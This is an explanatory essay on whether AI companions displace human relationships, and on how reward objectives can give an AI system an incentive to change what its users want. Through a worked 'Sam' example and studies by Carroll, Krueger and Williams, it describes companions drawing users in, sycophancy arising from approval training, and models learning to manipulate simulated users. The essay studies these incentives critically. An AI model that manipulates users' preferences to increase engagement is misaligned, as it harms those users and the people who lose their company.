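Loneliness is the least useful of these tests. A man who drops all his friends for a chatbot may feel no lonelier than before, even though the chatbot has replaced them. Time spent with other people is a better test, but it can miss a loss of intimacy. A couple may spend as many evenings together as before while one of them tells her worries to a chatbot instead of her partner.

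### Adding AI and taking it away

Fang and colleagues ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which they randomly assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also set the topic of conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to leave them less dependent. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for both loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used them a lot.

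More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues required only five minutes a day, and participants chose how much longer to chat. Someone whose flatmate had just moved out might well have chatted more, felt lonelier and seen fewer people, all for that reason. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but every group used AI, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT at all replaced time with people.

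Zhao and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect. If the groups had started out equal, a random member of the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random member of the other about 53% of the time. But the difference was still there two weeks after the ban ended, at 0.16 standard deviations.

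The 14-day group also reported meeting more people each day, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They seemed to spend more time socializing too, though the average difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077).

The ban didn't significantly change participants' working hours. It should have lengthened them if AI had been helping people's social lives by getting their work done sooner. The participants' written answers suggest two other explanations. About 8% of the answers described asking people for help that the writer would normally have sought from AI, and 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. A further 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

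Only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the chatbots were displacing human contact mostly without serving as companions. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to bleed a radiator instead of phoning his father gets a good answer but misses a chat with his father. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, people who used the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as people who used a neutral one. The two results are compatible, because both kinds of chatbot can answer practical questions that people would otherwise ask each other.

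The ban's results warrant some caution. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better for it. The 14-day group could earn $80 for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

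### A year on Character.AI

Few studies have followed companion users for more than about a month. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. A β of −0.17 means that someone whose use was one standard deviation higher typically spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Multiplying the two links gives the part of the association with well-being that runs through human company:

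−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Even if all of this were cause and effect, then, it would be a very small harm for the average user.

The link may not be causal. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone had started spending less time with others. A user who had moved to a new city might have had few people to see, felt low and talked to Character.AI more as a result. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have needed to ask about this time in both surveys and check whether heavier users went on to lose more of it.

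The study gives better evidence about how chatbot use develops. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were using them more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they already did so. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But 108 people, about a quarter of those who took part in the follow-up, had stopped using Character.AI by then, so any displacement may have been temporary for them.

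### The Gallup survey of young people

A survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital suggests that AI companions have not replaced friends on a large scale so far. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship with someone they saw in person.

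Even if all of the 7% without a close friend they met in person used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so nearly four in five companion users, at a minimum, had such a friend.

People can have both AI companions and human relationships. In an American survey cited in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 15% of adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. But a survey taken once can't show whether people see their friends or partners less often than before.

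In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI companions were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. Companion use was also more common among people who had online-only friends.

Online-only friendships may be a useful precedent, since people once worried that they would replace in-person ones. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian account of a survey, reports that only 4% of respondents had close digital friendships but no friend they met in person. Of those with close online friends, 68% wanted more time with friends in real life. The comparison with AI is limited because an online friend is still a person who needs sleep, has troubles of her own and might suggest meeting up.

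Most young people don't seem to be infatuated with their AI companions. In most countries, the most common rating of the relationship was medium. Almost half of the Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% of the Polish users. The researchers advise caution in comparing these ratings with those for human friendships, because young people may expect different things from an AI companion than from a friend.

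Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers another survey, by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, in 11 countries. Most of the young people with an AI companion said they found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is weak evidence that the companion has replaced anyone, because nearly everyone has a relative they would rather not confide in.

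### What people in AI relationships describe

Interviews can show how AI companionship might displace human relationships, though not how common this is. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most shared screenshots of important moments in their chats. The relationships typically started when something was missing from the person's life, and grew because the intimacy was always available and required little of them.

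Some participants came away better prepared for a human partner. They had practised talking about their feelings and had a clearer idea of what they wanted, and some felt more confident about waiting for a person who would treat them well. Others developed expectations that a person was unlikely to meet, or lost interest in putting effort into human intimacy. Some compared their relationship with the AI companion to a drug they couldn't quit.

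Both kinds of participant had raised their standards. That might lead a young woman to leave a boyfriend who belittles her, or to reject a good partner who is sometimes tired and distracted. The interviews don't show which happens more often, particularly because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online communities devoted to AI companions, where people who tried one and got bored are unlikely to stay.

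Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interview, four of them within three months. Some people later went back to their companion. Still, a romance that lasts ten weeks threatens someone's chances of finding a partner much less than one that lasts through their twenties.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community for human–AI romance. They propose that an AI partner intensifies the user's emotional state because it mostly goes along with the user. On this account, a hopeful person recovering from a bad break-up might become bolder with other people, while someone withdrawing from the world might withdraw further.

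This would explain why the same app seems to help one person and isolate another. But users may also credit or blame the AI for improvements or declines that had already begun. To rule this out, the researchers would need to know how users were doing before they met their AI partner, and interviews with people already in such relationships provide only their memories of that time.

Replacing people with an AI also leaves users vulnerable if the companion changes, however good its conversation is. When Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users grieved so badly that the moderators of its Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines. Users who had let their friendships lapse would have had no close friends to turn to when they lost the companion.

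### Relief for people with few alternatives

Fairly good evidence shows that chatbots can relieve loneliness for a short time. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, an AI companion reduced loneliness as much as talking to a human stranger did, and more than journaling or using a task-focused AI assistant. De Freitas attributes the relief to feeling heard. But the relief didn't build up over a week, and Kirk and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being from friendly chatbots compared with reserved ones.

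Other research has found benefits that lasted longer. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion app improved college students' emotional and general well-being compared with students who were not assigned the app. In another study, 3% of Replika users said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. People can be wrong about what stopped them, but if even a few were right, that matters more than a small change in average loneliness.

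How much good a companion does depends a great deal on what the user would otherwise have had. Texting a fellow student relieved first-semester students' loneliness, but texting a chatbot didn't, which is a good reason to put students in touch with each other. Such introductions are much less help to a night-shift worker who lives alone, or to a teenager who can't safely tell anyone at home that he is gay. If nobody else was going to listen to them, the chatbot hasn't displaced anyone. Linthicum and fellow organizers of a Stanford workshop say the benefits include a safe place to explore one's identity, low-stakes practice of social skills, and support for people who have no other options.

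The people with the fewest alternatives may be the most likely to become dependent. Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* describes a 2026 study by the Rithm Project in which 18% of young people relied on AI for emotional support. They fell into two groups. Most of the "social processors" always had someone to turn to in person, but only 7% of the "private processors" did. The private processors were also more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

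Earlier research on the internet found a different pattern. The World Happiness Report (2026) notes that internet use had more negative effects on people who were highly active socially, as we would expect if it displaced time offline, since they had more company to lose. An isolated person has little company to lose but might lose the motive to look for it, and that loss wouldn't appear in a record of how she spends her time now.

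### Why displacement could go unnoticed

Small average effects are reassuring only if most people are affected in roughly the same way. Suppose an AI companion leads 5% of its users to spend five fewer hours a week with other people and has no effect on the rest. The average drop is 15 minutes a week, or 0.025 standard deviations if weekly social time has a standard deviation of ten hours. A trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 in each group, the chance is about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

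The average could even be zero if the other 95% each gained 16 minutes a week with people, perhaps because the companion had made them a little more confident. Pang and colleagues' amplifier would produce this kind of result. Researchers could look for it by checking whether social time comes to vary more from person to person in the group with a companion, or by deciding in advance to examine people who start with few friends.

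Displacement could also be too slow for a trial of a few weeks to detect. Imagine a woman with ten friends who loses touch with a fifth of them every year and makes two new ones, so the number stays at ten. She then gets an AI companion, becomes slightly less inclined to go out, and makes only one new friend a year. After four weeks, the expected difference is less than a tenth of a friend. After five years, she has between six and seven friends, and the number eventually settles at five. She never dropped a friend for the AI and would not have noticed it replacing anyone.

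In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older, but how much they used it each day made no difference. This is a hint of slow change, since it is what we would expect if people gradually lose the habit of asking each other for things. But early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways too.

The people most at risk are also the hardest to study. Zhao and colleagues could only include users who would give up AI for $40 a week, and someone in love with a chatbot might refuse even $400. In Zhang and colleagues' year-long study, the heaviest users at the start were less likely to answer the second survey. Many participants had simply left the recruitment website, and the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but the people whose lives had changed most could easily be among those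 who didn't respond.

Studies of users also leave out the people around them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to an AI, friends and relatives lose company and support too. If a man talks about his troubles with an app instead of with his brother, the brother has one less chance to talk about his own.

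## Choosing an objective when the system can change what users want

If using an AI companion changes what people prefer, the company that makes it has to decide which preferences to serve, even if it wants only to serve its users and always knows what they prefer. For example, a woman might prefer to spend her evenings with friends in January but with the companion in June. Talking with her on those June evenings would satisfy her current preference, but the companion may have caused that preference.

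*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference of this kind differs from helping someone pursue a commitment that they have thought about and can still revise. Developers need a more definite target, because training a system requires a number to maximize. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight candidate objectives and found that each either rewards questionable influence on the user or rules out too much.

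### A model in which the user can change

AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a number. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. When the reward function represents a person's preferences, researchers normally assume that it stays fixed.

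Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model, the user has a state of mind, written θ (theta), and each state of mind has its own reward function. An action can change the user as well as the world, so the model needs the probability of both together:

T(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

This is the probability that the world will be in state *s*ₜ₊₁ and the user in state θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given their present states and the system's action *a*ₜ.

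The state of mind includes anything that affects how the person rates an action, such as beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a new belief as a change in reward, but they doubt that current methods of learning from human feedback can separate the two. So we can't tell from the model whether someone like Nora, who replaced phone calls to a friend with an app, has learned something or come to want something else.

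A small example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Sam uses a companion for ten days. Each day it can point him towards other people (perhaps by suggesting that he ring a friend), draw him in (by telling him how much it enjoys their talks and keeping him up late), or do nothing. His ratings depend on whether he is sociable, meaning that he values human company, or attached, meaning that he has come to prefer the AI.

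| | Point outward | Draw in | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable Sam | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Attached Sam | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Sam starts out sociable. If the companion draws him in, he becomes attached the next day. Either of the other actions makes him sociable again. Real people change more slowly and less completely, but the simple version makes the arithmetic easy to check.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the user might come to have. Sam's situation is ambiguous because his sociable self would want the companion to spend each day encouraging him to see other people, while his attached self would want it to keep him engaged with it. If both selves agreed on the best policy, it wouldn't matter whose ratings the developer used.

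To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the user's states of mind under a policy with those under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it leads to different states of mind than inaction would. In the example, Sam stays sociable under inaction, so drawing him toward the companion counts as influence and encouraging him to see other people doesn't. The definition also covers changes that are only side effects, so the system doesn't have to plan to change anyone.

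### The eight candidates

In the formulas below, *r*(*a*, θ) is the rating that a user in state θ gives to action *a*, and Σ sums the ratings over all *n* days. We write θₜ⁰ for the state the user would have been in on day *t* if the system had done nothing. When the outcome is uncertain, the system maximizes the expected total.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Whose ratings count |
|---|---|---|
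| Real-time reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θₜ) | The user as he is on each day |
| Final reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θₙ₊₁) | The user as he is after the last day |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θ₁) | The user as he was at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θₜ⁰) | The user as he would have been each day without the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θₜ), with θₜ = θₜ⁰ every day | The user as he is on each day, with a ban on changing him |
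| Myopic reward | *r*(*a*ₜ, θₜ), one day at a time | The user as he is today, with no thought for tomorrow |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θ*) | One version of the user, θ*, which the developer picks |
| ParetoUD | No single total. It requires Σ *r*(*a*ₜ, θ) ≥ Σ *r*(nothing, θ) for every θ | Every version of the user, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction |

ParetoUD is short for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". Among the policies that pass its test, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the user without making another version worse off.

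### Letting the changed user judge

Real-time reward can reward a companion for changing what its user wants, even though it seems fair to judge each day by the person who lives through it. If the companion draws Sam in every day, he gives it a 4 on the first day and a 7 on each of the other nine, for a total of 67. If it points him outward every day, it earns only 60. The companion does best by drawing Sam in despite the low first rating, because this changes him into a user who likes being drawn in.

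Systems that recommend videos or articles and learn to maximize clicks over a long period come closest to this objective. A chatbot would too if a company trained it to collect as many thumbs-up ratings as possible over a long conversation.

Using the total also assumes that a 7 from attached Sam means more satisfaction than a 6 from sociable Sam, but he may just have become a more generous rater. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman initially rates inaction 5 and the action that changes her 0. After the change, she rates them 25 and 20. Leaving her alone for ten days gives a total of 50. Changing her on the first day, repeating the action for the next eight and doing nothing on the last gives 185, although at every step she would rather the system did nothing.

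Even if sociable Sam dreaded becoming attached and rated being drawn in much lower than 4, as a defender of real-time reward might expect, the low rating might not protect him. A rating below −3 would be enough over ten days, but over 100 days he would need one below −93, because his attached self would give high ratings on the other 99 days. Attached Sam could then respond by raising his own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that such a contest between a person's two selves has no natural end.

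Final reward makes things worse, even though people are often better judges of an experience afterwards than during it. Attached Sam rates all ten days, including the first, so drawing him in earns 70 points rather than 60. It would score higher even if the companion had only one day, because drawing him in creates the attached Sam who rates that day.

Ordinary approval training resembles final reward, since a rater judges a reply after reading all of it. If the opening flatters the rater, the whole reply may get a higher score. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain sycophancy. Their comparisons between the eight objectives and real training methods depend on idealized assumptions, such as that the system can tell a user's state of mind.

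### Going back to the unchanged user

Initial reward counts only Sam's original ratings, which seems to leave the companion no reason to change him. Because he started out sociable, the companion points him outward, for 60 points against 40. If he had already been attached when he installed the app, the same objective would have the companion draw him in for all ten days, even if a weekend with his brother had revived his taste for company.

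Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants at the start and then optimizes for that over many sessions. If the client initially approves of an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot encourages it, though he might have come to question it on his own.

Maximizing initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it is meant to protect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and no longer wants to be a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

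Natural shifts reward avoids some of this lock-in. If Sam starts out attached, he would recover after one day of inaction, so the objective rates the remaining nine days by his sociable preferences. The companion therefore draws him in on the first day and points him toward other people after that. However, some people would become more isolated without the app, perhaps because their friends have moved away, and the objective would then use the preferences they would have when more isolated. It doesn't help the poet either, since his ambition would persist under inaction.

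The constrained version forbids the system from influencing what users want. It works well for Sam. Encouraging him to see other people leaves him as sociable as he would have been anyway, so the companion may do it every day. But the constraint forbids good changes along with bad ones. A chatbot that may not alter how a client thinks can't provide much therapy, and one that helps a shy person become confident would break the rule. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the constraint permits only inaction.

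Inaction is also hard to define for a companion. It could mean staying silent, answering like an ordinary assistant or not existing, and a lonely user might develop differently in each case. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor.

Kanwal and Tran would also replace the ban with a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Suppose the companion maximizes real-time reward but may leave Sam attached on no more than three of the ten days. It then points him outward for six days and starts drawing him in on the seventh, for a total reward of 61. A limit of one day would remove the incentive to draw him in, and so would a strict enough limit on how much his preferences can change overnight. They acknowledge that choosing such limits is a moral decision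 as well as a technical one.

### Picking one version of the user, or satisfying them all

A developer might decide that sociable Sam is right and use his ratings throughout. This approach, called privileged reward, gives the answer most people would probably want in Sam's case. But the ratings alone don't justify choosing sociable Sam over attached Sam.

Carroll and colleagues compare two stories. Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a believer and wants more. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, though some would find that paternalistic. But the ratings and the effects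 of each action are the same in both stories, so no formula that uses only the ratings can give different answers.

Sam's numbers would equally fit a case where a music app gets a reluctant beginner to practise the piano until he loves it.

One option is to optimize for what an idealized version of the user would want. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But the developer can't ask this idealized user for ratings, so they would have to guess what that user would prefer.

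ParetoUD avoids choosing between versions of the user by requiring a policy that none of them would reject in favour of inaction. In Sam's case, let *o* be the number of days on which the companion points him outward and *d* the number on which it draws him in. Compared with inaction, sociable Sam gains one point on each outward day and loses one on each day it draws him in, so he accepts the policy only if *o* is at least *d*. Attached Sam loses three points on each outward day and gains two on each day it draws him in, so he accepts only if 2*d* is at least 3*o*. Both conditions hold only when *o* and *d* are zero, so inaction is the only policy that ParetoUD allows for Sam.

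The test isn't always so restrictive. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's possible future selves disagree about which is better, but all think staying undecided is worst. The test therefore allows an AI system to encourage either career. Kanwal and Tran still expect the test to lead to inaction in many real situations, because a person's possible selves rarely agree this much.

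Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective is the right one. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants are changing even without a theory of how to do it. They also suggest that if no option is better than inaction in the eyes of every version of the user, the developer should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Short and long horizons

Changing how far ahead a system plans might seem a simpler remedy than changing its objective. Over *n* days, drawing Sam in earns 4 + 7(*n* − 1), or 7*n* − 3, in real-time reward, while pointing him outward earns 6*n*. The totals are equal over three days, and drawing him in earns more over four or more. A companion that planned only two days ahead would point sociable Sam outward.

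Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a user who has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one. If the changed user gives higher ratings on average in the long run, a system that maximizes real-time reward will change the user as long as it plans far enough ahead. A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that looks only one reply ahead can't learn a strategy that takes a month to carry out.

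But myopic reward, which makes the companion plan only one day ahead, protects only users who already lean towards human company. If Sam starts out attached, the companion draws him in every day, because he rates that 7 and the alternatives 5 and 2. The same product would then send one user out to see friends and keep another at home, depending on what each preferred at the start.

A system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harm. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and a system that optimizes only for today's clicks will choose it. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this kind of clickbait. A system with a longer horizon may stop misleading people, but it may also learn to build addictive habits, which increase use only over time.

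No planning horizon is necessarily safe. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing the user loses 10 points at each of the first two steps. It then gains 9 points, and one point less at each later step, because the appeal wears off. Leaving the user alone gains one point per step. Influencing the user gives the higher total if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not if it plans over a shorter or longer horizon. In another example, which they admit is contrived, the better choice switches every time the horizon grows by one step.

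It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the person would go on watching in that session. That prediction depended on what the system would recommend later, and the company kept updating it with new results. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads towards the best plan for the whole session, even though the system chooses only one video at a time.

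### Incentives that training can reveal

A learning method may reward long-term influence even if its designers intend it to be short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. A present incentive is revealed if the learning method would find that behaviour with enough training, and hidden if it wouldn't. A small change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

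In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own past choices. Defecting earns half a point more in the present round but loses a full point in the next. A learner that optimizes only for the present round should always defect, and nearly all did in the basic version of the test.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often began to cooperate, giving up points in the present round for more in the next. Each learner still adjusted itself only to the present round, but those that had cooperated earlier had an advantage when the researchers compared scores, so their copies spread.

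Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training, which selects the best-performing systems, made the service better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The result shows that this kind of selection can increase changes in users' interests. It doesn't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the possibility of change into the simulation.

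The extra change appeared only in systems that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. A developer who tested an early version below that accuracy might therefore see no problem.

As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that a learner couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

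A company could recreate the same incentive without meaning to. Suppose it trains each version of a companion only on ratings of single replies, but keeps whichever version has retained the most users after three months. The training doesn't reward a version for changing its users, but the company is more likely to keep a version that happens to make users attached to it.

A system with an incentive to change what users want may still not learn how. Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated users' ratings, and the models learned to manipulate, but they targeted users who were already inclined to reward harmful replies. Exploiting that inclination is easier than changing what someone wants, and the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to change users' preferences.

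### When the first rating is inflated

So far, sociable Sam has disliked being drawn in, but a supernormal stimulus would appeal to him from the start. Suppose he rates being drawn in at 8 instead of 4, above being pointed towards his friends, and everything else stays the same. The table shows what the companion would do under each objective, with the total score in brackets where there is one.

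| Objective | If sociable Sam rates drawing in at 4 | If he rates it at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Draw in (67) | Draw in (71) |
| Final reward | Draw in (70) | Draw in for nine days, then point outward (78) |
| Initial reward | Point outward (60) | Draw in (80) |
| Natural shifts reward | Point outward (60) | Draw in (80) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Point outward (60) | Point outward for nine days, then draw in (62) |
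| Myopic reward | Point outward | Draw in |
| Privileged reward, using sociable Sam's ratings | Point outward (60) | Draw in (80) |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Draw in |

The objectives that rely on the unchanged Sam no longer protect him, because he now asks for what will change him. ParetoUD, which previously forbade everything, now recommends that the companion draw him in every day. Both versions of Sam now prefer this to any alternative, so the situation is no longer ambiguous by Carroll and colleagues' definition. Requiring a person's earlier and later selves to agree does little good if the same exaggerated cue appeals to both.

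Final reward produces an odd result now that sociable Sam rates being drawn in more highly than attached Sam does. The companion draws him in for nine days and restores him on the tenth, so that sociable Sam makes the final evaluation.

Only the constraint against changing the user still stops the companion from drawing Sam in, but it fails on the last day. It compares Sam's state on each of the ten days with what his state would have been if the companion had done nothing. If the companion draws him in on day ten, he becomes attached on day eleven, which the constraint doesn't cover. A developer could fix this by extending the constraint to the day after the last action.

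Inflated first ratings and drifting preferences are problems that need separate solutions. If the developer corrected Sam's first rating from 8 to 4, real-time and final reward would still favour drawing him in, because his preferences would still change. If his rating stayed at 8 but his preferences never changed, every objective would favour drawing him in, and even the constraint would allow it because he would remain sociable.

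Sam may also enjoy those evenings as much as the 8 suggests, and the number alone doesn't show whether it exaggerates their value to him. He could even enjoy every one of them while losing touch with his friends so gradually that his daily ratings never fall. The ratings would then leave out the main harm, and no way of combining them could reveal it.

Later ratings can correct a first impression, as they did for the friendlier models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A developer who waited a month might learn that Sam's 8 should have been a 5. But even with accurate ratings from both versions of Sam, the developer would have to decide which version the companion should serve.

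## Which changes in preference are legitimate

People change what other people want all the time. A good teacher can get a bored pupil to love poetry, and a man who never cared for hills may come to love hillwalking after marrying a keen walker. Hardly anyone would say the teacher or the wife had done something wrong. So an AI companion hasn't wronged its user just because he wants different things after a year of talking to it. Anyone who objects to the change has to explain what is bad about it.

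Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a change in preference is legitimate, and three invented cases help to compare them. A shy man who used to avoid making friends practises conversation with an AI for six months, gains confidence and starts to want friends. A woman of 74 begins talking to an AI companion after her husband dies, and within a year she prefers it to the friends she used to see twice a week. A boy of 17 who has confided in an AI since he was 11 has never had a close friend and doesn't want one.

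| Test | Shy man | Widow | Teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self approve? | Yes | Probably not | He was eleven and had no settled view |
| Does the later self approve? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person want to have this preference? | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps, but the AI may have shaped that too |
| Did the person steer the change, with a real chance to stop? | Yes | It depends on the app | Barely |
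| Can the person still form close human relationships? | Yes, better than before | Yes, if her friendships survive | Doubtful |

The shy man passes every test, so his case can't help us choose between them. The tests disagree about the other two.

### Earlier and later selves

In the week of the funeral, the widow would probably have been appalled to learn that she would soon rather talk to software than to her oldest friends. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example in which an earlier self like hers seems to have authority. A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he does ask, in middle age,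 she may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that his cynical older self can't release her from it.

Parfit doesn't extend this to every change of mind. If a general orders an attack and tells his troops to ignore any later order, they should still retreat if he later tells them to. The earlier request overrides the later one only when the person's judgement is clouded, as with a smoker begging for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, or when the person has changed so deeply that it is natural to speak of a new self. The widow fits neither description well. She isn't craving anything, and she has the same memories, tells the same jokes and has the same opinions of her son-in-law as before.

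Another problem with the argument, which Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians*, is that if the older Russian is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away land that the older one would inherit. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so perhaps neither her promise nor her marriage vows still bind her.

Earlier selves can also be ignorant. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Their friends have all done it and love it. But nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire before becoming one, and the friends now have vampires' tastes, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about what a human should choose. Paul thinks that having a first child raises the same problem. The widow's horror in the week of the funeral was partly based on a guess, since she knew little about either companions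 or widowhood. Her contentment a year later is weak evidence for the same reason as the vampires' enthusiasm. Unlike the vampires, she never faced one big choice, but decided about three hundred times to talk to the companion for an evening.

The later self's approval is even easier to get. Cult members, for example, usually approve of their cult. The young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed saw their AI relationships as meeting their mental health needs, though one found it hard to tell whether the companion was giving the right answer or just a welcome one. Still, later choices are sometimes better considered. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines how moral preferences shift over time, suggests that some people are still working out what they want when they make their first choices. It argues that an AI developer can't decide which choices to follow without understanding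 why they changed.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), would count past, present and future selves together, giving each a weight. Suppose the widow's earlier self rates an evening with friends 8 and an evening with the companion 3, while her later self rates them 4 and 7. If the earlier self has weight *w* and the later self has the rest, the totals are

friends = 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*)

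companion = 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, friends win 6 to 5. If the earlier self gets a quarter of the weight, the companion wins 6 to 5. The result flips at *w* = 0.375, and we can't derive the right weight from the ratings.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a reason to trust the later self in some cases. Someone may take a music class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. She is trying to acquire a value she only half understands, and she expects to understand it better as she learns. The shy man resembles her if, while he practised, he already had some sense that friendship would be worth the trouble. But neither the widow nor the teenager was trying to become someone who prefers an AI.

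### Wanting to want something

We could ask the widow whether she is glad to have her new preference or wishes she still looked forward to seeing her friends. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this kind of question is central to free will. As Pomona College's notes on his theory explain, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict's will is not free, because he takes the drug out of a desire he would rather not act on. If the widow wishes she still wanted her friends' company, we can call the change a harm by her standards rather than ours.

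The question works badly for the teenager, who may never have asked it. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which desires move him a "wanton", a definition quoted in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Or the teenager may have asked the question and be happy with what he wants, but his idea of a good life comes from the same six years of conversations, because a desire about one's desires is as easy to influence as any other.

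In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to counting only the preferences people would still hold with full information or without their biases. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that can't be settled from a list of preferences. One alternative they describe is to treat a new value as an improvement if the person who holds it sees it as correcting an error or omission in the old one.

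That is a useful thing to ask the widow. If she says that she had gone to those lunches out of duty for thirty years and had only now noticed, her new preference corrects an oversight. If all she can say is that her friends have become tiring, it probably doesn't.

### How the change came about

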